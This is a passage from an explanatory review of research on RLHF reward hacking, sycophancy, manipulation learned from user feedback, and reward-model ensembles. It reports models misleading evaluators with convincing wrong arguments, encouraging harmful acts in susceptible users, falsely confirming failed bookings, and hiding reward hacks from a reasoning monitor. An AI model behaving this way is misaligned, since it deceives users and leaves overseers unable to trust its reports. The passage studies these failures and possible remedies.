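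Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers directly. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the rewards, so the details of those rewards matter.

### A story that neither model could read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the blog track of the 2026 ICLR conference. They had meant to build on the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. When they ran the original code for the reading task, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as expected. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that came with the code chose B in 88.5% of cases.

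They found the likely cause in the code, which gave the policy only the opening of each story, in a prompt limited to 482 tokens. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set as lacking enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o could answer at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so these classifications are reasonable evidence.

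The reward model had even less information. During training it received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but no part of the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The policy usually couldn't work out the answer either, so the obvious way to increase its reward was to guess and then argue convincingly.

This differs from the situation Lang and colleagues analyse, where the AI knows what happened and the annotator doesn't. In most of the reading questions, the policy wasn't hiding an answer it knew. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model that can find the right answer will learn to argue for a wrong one.

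Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. This required a model that could take longer inputs, so they replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

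To find out which changes mattered, they kept the new model and instructions but went back to using shortened stories and withholding them from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But the reward hacking did not return by their definition, which requires accuracy to fall as reward rises. This counts against their claim that the two faults entirely explain the original reward hacking, since the new model or the new instructions must also have made a difference. Their definition is also narrow, because a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance may still be learning to sound convincing.

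The re-examination doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers had become more persuasive, which was the original paper's most worrying result. Only a human study could settle that, and the re-examination did not include one. It also covered just one of the three set-ups, with few training runs, because each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

Even if they had, people might have been better off. Suppose wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of all answers, as in the corrected experiment, while the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original one. Wrong answers that people approved would then fall from about 24% to 20% of all answers. People would be misled less often, though the remaining mistakes would be harder to catch.

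### Was the flaw part of the design?

In reply, Wen and colleagues said that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate flawed human supervision. They still regard the deception as unintended, because they had not prompted the language models to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded them for it. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a real annotator, who doesn't have time to check a long article for every answer. They defended shortening the stories on the grounds that popular training software does the same and many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

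The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. The study's evaluators would have had to read more than a thousand words a minute to finish an average passage in the time allowed, so a judge who hasn't read the text is plausible. But an annotator's lack of time is no reason to hide the text from the policy, since a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about stories would try to make sure it could read them.

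Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper presented its training as standard and mentioned neither the shortening nor the missing story. The earlier research that Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent also helped its judges, for example by marking which quotations appeared in the text. Without such help, a reward model can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

The programming experiment has similar but milder problems. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward was a rule about passing two easy tests, so the result concerns a stand-in for annotators' approval.

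The human results still show that training against a reward model that can't check facts can produce arguments that fool people. Evaluators approved more of the trained models' mistakes, and the models had learned to get that approval without receiving any feedback from those evaluators. But the original figures are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a well-built system.

Chandna and colleagues consider it clearly true that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. They doubt only that we can learn much from Wen and colleagues' findings about how much ordinary training on annotator feedback leads models to act on that incentive.

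### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Annotators can also reward a false answer that they could have checked, because it agrees with the person who asked. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training on such a bias makes a model more sycophantic. They study prompts in which a user reveals a false belief, and sort the possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that don't.

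Their analysis starts from the ideal result of RLHF with a KL penalty. For a prompt x and reply y, the trained policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · e^(k·r(x,y))

Here π_base is the policy before this training, r is the learned reward, and k is the strength of optimisation, which is the inverse of the KL penalty's weight. Training thus multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(k·r) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Let m₁ be the average of e^(k·r) over the base policy's agreeing replies and m₀ its average over the correcting ones. If the base policy sometimes gives both kinds of reply, training makes agreement more common exactly when m₁ > m₀.

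Suppose the base policy endorses a user's mistake in 20% of its replies, and annotators prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing replies score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than correcting ones. Each increase of 1 in k multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The trained policy agrees 27% of the time at k = 1, 66% at k = 5 and 94% at k = 10, so a strongly optimised policy rarely corrects the user even though annotators preferred the correction 40% of the time.

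But if the base policy never endorses the mistake, optimisation has no agreeing replies to make more likely. Shapira and colleagues expect little amplification when a model is confident enough in its knowledge that the user's opinion doesn't affect its answers.

Weak optimisation increases agreement when agreeing replies have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, rare replies with very high scores can reverse this. Suppose all agreeing replies score 1, while nine in ten correcting replies score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3, so a little optimisation increases it. But at k = 2, m₀ is about 41 and m₁ about 7, so the policy learns to give the excellent corrections. A developer therefore can't safely predict the effect of heavy training from a light trial run.

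A reward model won't necessarily favour agreement just because annotators usually do. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward favours agreement on average only if the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply are positive. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that reply is dangerously wrong. In log-odds, the nine mild preferences add up to about +3.6 and the one strong rejection is about −4.6, so the reward favours correction on average even though annotators prefer agreement in most pairs.

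Annotators might prefer agreement because it seems kinder to the user or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as ordinary users do. Asking annotators for their reasons may not reveal which reason applies, because people in Wu's experiment readily explained choices they hadn't made.

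To see how common the bias is, the researchers took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt they generated 64 replies that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with public reward models trained on human preferences. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the supportive replies scored higher on average. The reward models ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were no less biased.

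The researchers had a different model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

These results show a bias on a large minority of prompts, but the reward models favoured the truth on most. The 30–40% figure may also partly reflect style. The researchers produced the two sets of replies with different instructions, and a reward model may score the supportive ones higher for their warmer tone, regardless of whether they agree. The reward models are smaller than those leading developers use, so the figure may not apply to commercial chatbots.

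### Taking the bias back out

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief:

r_corrected = r − λ, where λ = max(0, (1/k) · ln(m₁/m₀))

In the example with the 60% preference, λ is about 0.41 at every value of k, which exactly cancels the advantage annotators gave to agreement. The trained policy then endorses the mistake 20% of the time, just as it did before training. This policy is provably the closest, in KL divergence, to the result of ordinary RLHF among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy. It should therefore keep as much as possible of what the model learned from the rest of the feedback.

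The correction prevents sycophancy from growing but does not remove what was already there. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers suggest using a single average penalty. That would keep sycophancy from rising overall, but it could still rise on some prompts.

The harder problem is that developers need to know which beliefs are false and which replies endorse them to apply the penalty. This is feasible for quiz questions but much less so for a business plan or a quarrel with a friend, where flattery may matter more. A reply can also support a belief by leaving out the evidence against it. If an automatic detector misses such replies, training with the penalty will favour them. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy when one reply was chosen from several, but they have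 not tested their own correction in a full training run.

### How much annotators' approval can be trusted

Like *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports an experiment in which approval and honesty diverged. RLHF increased the share of responses that received evaluators' top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace test, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and the other two by about 4% each. These figures measure wording and ratings, and vague wording doesn't always leave a reader with a false belief, but they do suggest that the problem extends beyond one faulty set of reading questions.

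The incentive to mislead annotators is well established. Lang and colleagues' theorem shows how it arises when annotators miss part of what happened, and Shapira and colleagues show that it can also arise from a mild preference for agreement. Models can learn to exploit a reward that doesn't distinguish convincing arguments from correct ones, and people then miss many of the mistakes. But the evidence does not establish that competent RLHF on annotators' judgements usually leaves people more misled than they were before it. In the one direct test where both the policy and the reward model could read the source, accuracy rose by 23 points.

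Much therefore depends on what annotators can check. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements from people who see part of the record with a smaller number of expensive ones from people who see all of it. A developer could then also measure how often the two kinds of judgement differ, and so estimate how much of the approval a model receives depends on what annotators missed.

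## Does training on users' reactions teach models to manipulate them?

Users reveal a good deal about themselves as they talk, so a policy trained on their reactions can learn different tricks for different people. A policy trained on annotators' ratings can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general, because it has no information about who will judge a reply.

Suppose 98 of every 100 users give a thumbs up only if a chatbot talks them out of a harmful plan, and the other two give one only if it encourages the plan. If the chatbot can't tell these users apart, it gets 98 thumbs up by discouraging everyone and two by encouraging everyone, so training teaches it to discourage. If it can recognise the two, it gets all 100 by encouraging them and discouraging the rest, so the majority's good judgement no longer protects them.

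When a model is trained on users' reactions, the person rating a reply is also the person it affects. A user pleading for permission to start drinking again has a craving to satisfy, unlike an annotator who reads the plea. Users also tend to react straight away, before any harm shows.

Annotators lose some of their protection from manipulation when they chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, because the conversation gives the model information about them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out this exception. It also explains that developers want user feedback despite the risk because it is free, can increase use of the product, and lets a model adapt to each person's tastes.

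### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a language model on thumbs up and thumbs down. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers collected the conversations that got a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They then trained the model on those conversations with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which makes well-rated replies more probable and badly rated ones less so. This method suits thumbs ratings because it doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. The retrained model then started the next round.

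A second language model played the users. In most experiments this was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the researchers told it how to react. The conversations covered four kinds of situation, with about 128,000 different openings.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
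| Booking | A smooth booking, though the booking tool had failed and they couldn't see this | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice | The rest of the conversation, if they had tried something harmful and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that they were more likely to try it |
| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

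The starting model mostly behaved well, and new behaviour could arise only through random variation in its replies. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

The models learned these behaviors in conversations of only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not produce much more harm. Myopic training should remove the incentive to manipulate in the advice setting, where the model benefits from its first reply only later in the conversation. It would not remove the incentive to falsely confirm a booking, which earns a thumbs up immediately.

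### Two users in a hundred

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about their problems will reward it for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most gave good ratings for sound advice, but a minority gave them for encouragement. A short background for each user hinted that the susceptible ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

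When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model still learned to encourage harm in those users and to advise everyone else properly. The researchers gave one trained model two cases that differed only in the user's character traits, and it gave harmful advice in one and suitable advice in the other. The effect also appeared when the backgrounds didn't say that susceptible users were gullible, as long as the two groups differed in some other way.

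This makes the behaviour hard to find. The researchers ran the trained models through public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Even models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model, and those trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently. Such tests use general prompts, which lack the cues that set off the harmful advice. To find it, a developer would have to examine the model's replies to the kinds of users it had trained on, which an outside tester normally can't do.

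The researchers also asked a model trained with 10% susceptible users to reason privately in writing before replying, which it had not done during training. The model almost never rejected the harmful advice in its reasoning. Instead, it described the advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and often showed a willingness to deceive users for the users' own good. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of finding justifications for what they already want to do. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. It would therefore be risky to conclude from this reasoning that the model intended to manipulate anyone, or that a model with kind-sounding reasoning did not manipulate users.

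### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by adding two public datasets of safety examples, one of them Anthropic's, to every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, the model in the therapy setting remained about as harmful as it was without them. Its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, however, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the added examples were working.

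A likely reason is that the safety examples came from other conversations. The model learned from them how to answer similar questions, but in therapy conversations its only training signal was still the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that can tell the two kinds of conversation apart can score well on both.

Another remedy is to remove harmful conversations before the model can learn from them. The researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judge each conversation and discard the harmful ones. They tested three versions, in which the judge used a general instruction, a set of written principles or a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth, they used the discarded conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

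In the booking setting, the filter backfired. It stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Users still punished any mention of an error, so the model gained by avoiding the subject, and the judge was worse at recognising this new tactic. Users would have discovered a false confirmation when the ticket failed to arrive, but those who decide not to travel may never learn that there was an error.

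In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the models could still learn to behave harmfully. The harmful material that remained was borderline, and the judge had classified it as harmless. If users rate the most encouraging of the remaining replies highest, training still favours encouragement.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a related effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Words connected with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26%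 rise reflects the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking in the other run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

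Google's run did not involve user feedback, and its penalty changed what the model disclosed, while the booking filter changed what the model did. But both interventions acted on the form of misbehaviour that a judge could see and left the reward for misbehaving in place. When a judge detects such a problem, it is safer to find out what is rewarding it and change that, as Cursor's developers did when their coding agent began to avoid risky edits. Keeping a second judge entirely out of training also gives the developer some way to check whether the change worked.

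### How much depends on the users being simulated

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to be susceptible to manipulation. No real person in the study rewarded a chatbot for recommending drugs, and the researchers acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiments show how training on this kind of feedback affects a model, but not how much of it real users give.

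Their main defence is that a small minority of susceptible users is enough, and the 2% result makes this hard to dismiss. The booking setting doesn't need a susceptible minority, because anyone who can't see that the tool failed might thank an assistant for a booking that doesn't exist. Real customers would find out later and complain, but by then the developer might already have trained on the thumbs up.

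Real feedback is also much sparser. At the rate of heart reactions in Han and colleagues' data, a million messages would yield about 1,000 reactions. If 2% of users were susceptible, about 20 of those reactions would come from them, which is probably too few for a model to learn to treat them differently. A billion messages would yield about 20,000 reactions from susceptible users, which is much more likely to be enough, so the risk is greatest for the most popular products.

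The simulated set-up also differed from commercial training because, apart from the safety data, the model learned only from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Commercial developers normally score the same replies with other rewards too, and these may count against a harmful reply that a user liked.

Williams and colleagues did not run the experiment on real people because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Instead, they cite Wen and colleagues' human study of annotator feedback, which they think probably understates the effect on users. However, faults in that study's reading task weaken this support. The best evidence about real users comes from companies that trained models on users' reactions and published what went wrong.

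### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

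The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because that feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies.

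A simple calculation shows how a modest change in the rewards could have a large effect. Suppose the main reward gives an agreeable but wrong reply 0.5 less than an honest one, while the reward based on thumbs gives it 1 more. If thumbs have a weight of w and the main reward has the rest, the agreeable reply's advantage is

w × 1 − (1 − w) × 0.5

At a weight of 0.3, agreement's advantage over honesty is −0.05, so training favours honesty. At 0.4, the advantage is +0.1, so training favours agreement. Strong optimisation can then turn this small advantage into a habit of agreeing, as in Shapira and colleagues' analysis of annotators who slightly prefer agreement.

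Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive reactions.

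The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, and training had just made the model better at getting a thumbs-up. If people like being flattered, a test that measures how much they like a model will favour the flattering one. The testers' vague unease was better evidence because they were comparing the model's behaviour with a written standard.

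This is the best-documented case of a deployed model becoming more sycophantic after training on users' reactions, but it does not isolate the effect of that training. The same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data, among other things. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have caused the problem. It published no results for a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its account also does not suggest that the model had learned to single out susceptible users, as the model in the therapy experiment did.

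In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This could help with flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. But Carroll and colleagues' theorem about long horizons is a reason for caution, because a system that maximises satisfaction over months can also gain by making its users easier to satisfy. OpenAI's later promises seem more useful. It said it would test for sycophancy before each release and hold back a model with worrying behaviour, even if its A/B results were good.

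### What Meta found in its users' reactions

Meta runs AI characters that people chat with for fun and company on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them, the last released in April 2025. The main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences. The team also built models to predict how users would react to a reply, including whether they would give it a thumbs up or a heart and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

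In a small study, predictions of thumbs up and of continued conversation agreed well with annotators' preferences between versions. Nie and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models making these predictions were unsuitable for direct optimisation by reinforcement learning, and named four biases that would lead to reward hacking.

One problem is called delayed feedback. When a chatbot character asks a clarifying question, users tend not to give a thumbs up or down until they get the final answer, so a model that predicts these ratings learns to score a long answer above a question. This matters for the proposal that an uncertain AI should ask people what they want. A policy trained on these ratings would learn to guess instead, even if its users were happier with the answers that followed a question.

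Ending bias comes from users' habit of giving a thumbs up as they leave. People and characters also exchange thanks and compliments at the end of a conversation, so the model that predicts thumbs-ups learns to associate flattery with approval. The same habit could explain the affectionate sign-offs that Han and colleagues' model, also at Meta, learned from heart reactions. Flattery could score well whether or not it pleased anyone, because it occurred where people tend to leave a reaction.

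The share of reactions that are positive also varies a lot with what people are doing. Suppose nine in ten reactions to romantic role-play are positive, but only half of reactions to image requests are. A model can then predict reactions fairly well by recognising romance, without learning what makes a reply good. A policy trained on those predictions might get a higher score by turning an ordinary conversation romantic.

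The fourth bias, confounding context, arises because a user's earlier mood predicts their next reaction well. A cheerful user is likely to approve of almost anything. The team found that its models relied too much on signs of satisfaction earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest reply, which is the only thing the policy can change at that point.

These biases arise from when and why people press a button, so a developer would have to deal with them even if every user were well informed and none were gullible or deceived.

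Version 12 showed how such errors can mislead developers. Meta compared each new version with the previous one by having reward models choose between their replies. On samples of real users' conversations, the reward model chose version 12's replies 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On conversations with Meta's own testers, it chose them only 43.7% of the time. When Meta tested version 12 on the public, the share of users who engaged with it hardly changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team decided to treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that a version is exploiting errors in the reward model.

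After this, Meta used predicted reactions only as an additional score when selecting good replies for the model to imitate. This optimizes less strongly for reactions, because the model isn't trained to find whatever reply gets the highest predicted reaction.

Another experiment by the team shows that correcting the reward alone has limits. They removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so using emojis could not directly raise the reward. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the policy copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Flattery might persist in the same way, since one model version's conversations with users become training prompts for the next.

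Meta still optimised for users' behaviour to some extent, because it chose and adjusted versions by their effect on engagement in seven-day A/B tests. The most successful version increased engagement per active user by 19.4%. Choosing among a few versions gives much less opportunity to find a way to manipulate users than thousands of training steps do. But engagement figures can't distinguish people who talk for longer because they are enjoying themselves from people who do so because the character has made them reluctant to leave. The report also includes measures of safety and how well characters follow instructions, but not of whether users were glad of the time they spent.

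### Agreement that depends on who is asking

Users' reactions may reward flattery when annotators' judgements don't. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this in three public datasets of human preferences. They counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction or a challenge, because it is fine to agree with a correct claim, such as that Paris is in France. They measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

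Across all claims, the difference was 10.6 percentage points among Anthropic's crowdworkers, who chose replies as if they had written the requests themselves. It was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of judgements by annotators in five countries. Much of this preference was harmless, because it was often strongest when the user was right.

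When someone made an unfounded claim about morality or their relationships, the real users favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Anthropic's crowdworkers favoured it by 3.4 points, and the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. As the stakes rose from low to high, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points among the real users but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 among the crowdworkers.

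You would expect this if people find it harder to welcome a correction when the problem is their own. It also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who judge replies to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their conversations, replies and instructions, so the comparison can't prove that the difference comes from who is judging.

Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 admirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that judges seemed likely to confuse with agreement, and had a language model write a scoring guide for each. The guide for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. A small model trained with these guides agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained with guides that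 favoured the opposite values. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

The largest effect in the study came from telling a model about the user. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, each containing a claim that the model should not simply endorse. They gave these to 14 commercial and open models, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the person. Adding the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

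Earlier conversations had a smaller effect. A long discussion that revealed someone's personality raised the rate by about 2 points, even when someone else was now asking. An equally long series of maths, science and coding questions lowered it slightly. When such a series came between the profile and the message, the profile's effect fell from 7 points to 3.9.

Without any profile, the models also agreed inappropriately more often when the writer seemed closed to disagreement (34.2% of messages) than when the writer seemed open to it (14.0%). People who don't want to hear a correction are probably also the most likely to give it a thumbs down, so a model trained on reactions would gain the most by agreeing with them.

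This test shows that ordinary models already change how readily they agree according to who is asking. The model in the therapy experiment used the same ability to pick out susceptible users. The test doesn't show that user feedback caused this behavior, because nobody trained the models on reactions during it. The people were invented and their profiles were tidier than most real records, so the 7-point rise is not an estimate of what happens in everyday use.

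Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out, or summarising it differently, when a task calls for factual correction. Developers who train on users' reactions could similarly withhold profiles and past conversations from the policy during training. This would give up some of the personalisation that made user feedback attractive, and it would be only a partial defence because people reveal so much about themselves in their messages.

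## Does caution about uncertain rewards stop feedback from being gamed?

Withholding profiles makes users harder to manipulate, but their reactions can still reward manipulation. Developers can also lower the reward whenever they have reason to doubt it. As a practical substitute for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, they can train a group of reward models, called an ensemble, on people's judgements and lower the reward for any answer on which the models disagree.

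### Turning disagreement into a lower score

Reward models that learn from the same comparisons but start from different random settings usually agree about familiar answers. On unfamiliar ones they can differ widely, a sign that at least one is wrong. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the models' scores. Taking the average ignores disagreement. The worst-case rule uses the lowest score. The uncertainty-weighted rule subtracts the variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are, multiplied by a weight λ, from the average.

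Suppose three reward models give an answer scores of 2, 2 and −1.

| Rule | Calculation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (2 + 2 − 1)/3 | 1 |
| Worst case | Lowest of the three | −1 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, with λ = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 × 2 | 0 |
| Unifying formula, with β = 1 | −ln((e^−2 + e^−2 + e^1)/3) | 0.004 |

The last row comes from Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, who show that the other three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

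combined score = −β · ln(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is each model's score and β sets how cautious the rule is. In the example, the two high scores each contribute e^−2, or about 0.135, and the low score contributes e^1, or about 2.718, so the low score counts for much more than either high score. The average of the three terms is 0.996, and minus its logarithm is 0.004.

One way to derive the formula is to imagine an opponent who weights the scores to make the result as low as possible. The opponent can put extra weight on the lowest score, but a penalty of β times the KL divergence from equal weights is added to the weighted average. In the example, the opponent's best choice is to put 91% of the weight on −1. The weighted average is then −0.73, and the penalty adds just over 0.73. When β is very large, the penalty keeps the weights nearly equal, so the result is close to the plain average.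 As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the result approaches the lowest score.

The uncertainty-weighted rule matches the formula exactly if the scores follow a normal distribution and λ is 1/(2β). Otherwise it is an approximation, and can be a bad one. At β = 0.2, the formula gives about −0.78 for the three scores, but the approximation gives −4, far below any model's score. The variance is also hard to measure with so few models. With five, the estimate is typically off by about 71%.

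Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF. A policy with a weak penalty can move further from its starting point, to where the reward models are less reliable, so it makes sense to score it more cautiously.

But uncertainty alone doesn't justify caution. Reversing both minus signs in the formula raises the combined score to 1.62, and Hahami and colleagues derive that version from a standard Bayesian treatment of RLHF. The argument for the cautious version is that training selects for answers the reward models overrate. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how well the formula works in training.

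### If every model learns the same mistake

Now suppose the answer is flattering, and the people whose judgements trained all three reward models liked flattery. All three models score it 2, so there is no disagreement to penalise and all four rules give 2. The rules give 2 even if the same people would have given the answer −1 had they known the facts.

An ensemble can therefore detect some of the reward model's errors, but not errors that the trainers share. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an example of a shared error from 2017, when people judged video clips of a robot learning to grasp. They were poor at judging depth, and the robot learned to exploit this. A hundred reward models fitted to their judgements would have learned the same mistake. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth better.

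*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point. If the reward models' errors are unbiased, averaging more models brings the result of training closer to what a perfect reward would produce. If the models share an error, the reward hacking persists. Suppose each model overrates flattery by 3 points, plus or minus some random error of its own. Averaging many models removes the random error, but the average still overrates flattery by 3 points.

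Caution can make a shared error worse. Suppose three models give a flattering reply 1.8 each, but give a frank correction 3, 2 and 1, disagreeing because they were trained on few such answers. The correction has the higher average, 2 against 1.8. With β = 1, however, the cautious formula lowers the correction's score to 1.69 and leaves the flattering reply at 1.8, so the flattering reply ranks higher.

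Disagreement between reward models could reveal some of the trainers' errors if the models learned from different people. If two models learned from hurried annotators and a third from people who had checked the facts, a convincing falsehood might well score 2, 2 and −1, and the cautious formula would reduce its score to nearly zero. This would be one way to use the mixture of cheap and expensive judgements that Lang and colleagues suggest. But it would also penalise answers on which informed people have different opinions, and it would not catch a falsehood that fooled both groups.

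### Two early tests of ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested their three rules using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model labelled pairs of answers, and ensembles of five smaller models learned from its labels. The researchers could then see when a policy's score from the small models kept rising while its score from the large one fell. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the pairs at random to imitate disagreement among annotators.

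They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. Considering more answers never made the choice worse under the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules, but it did under the average rule when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the problem but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Without an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger to eliminate it, and performance suffered.

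These are good results, but the experiment treated the large model as right by definition, so it included no misled trainers. As in Wu's test of bad labels, random mislabelling is no substitute for misled trainers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human judgements for two of their three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. Some of their ensembles combined reward models that shared their initial training on general text and differed only in the later stage, when they were trained to predict rewards. Others combined models trained separately from the beginning, whose predictions differed more, which made them more useful. On a task of summarising online posts, a larger reward model scored the summary each method selected against an ordinary one from the same policy. The selected summary scored higher 85.3% of the time with a single reward model,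 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its initial training and 90% with a fully separate one.

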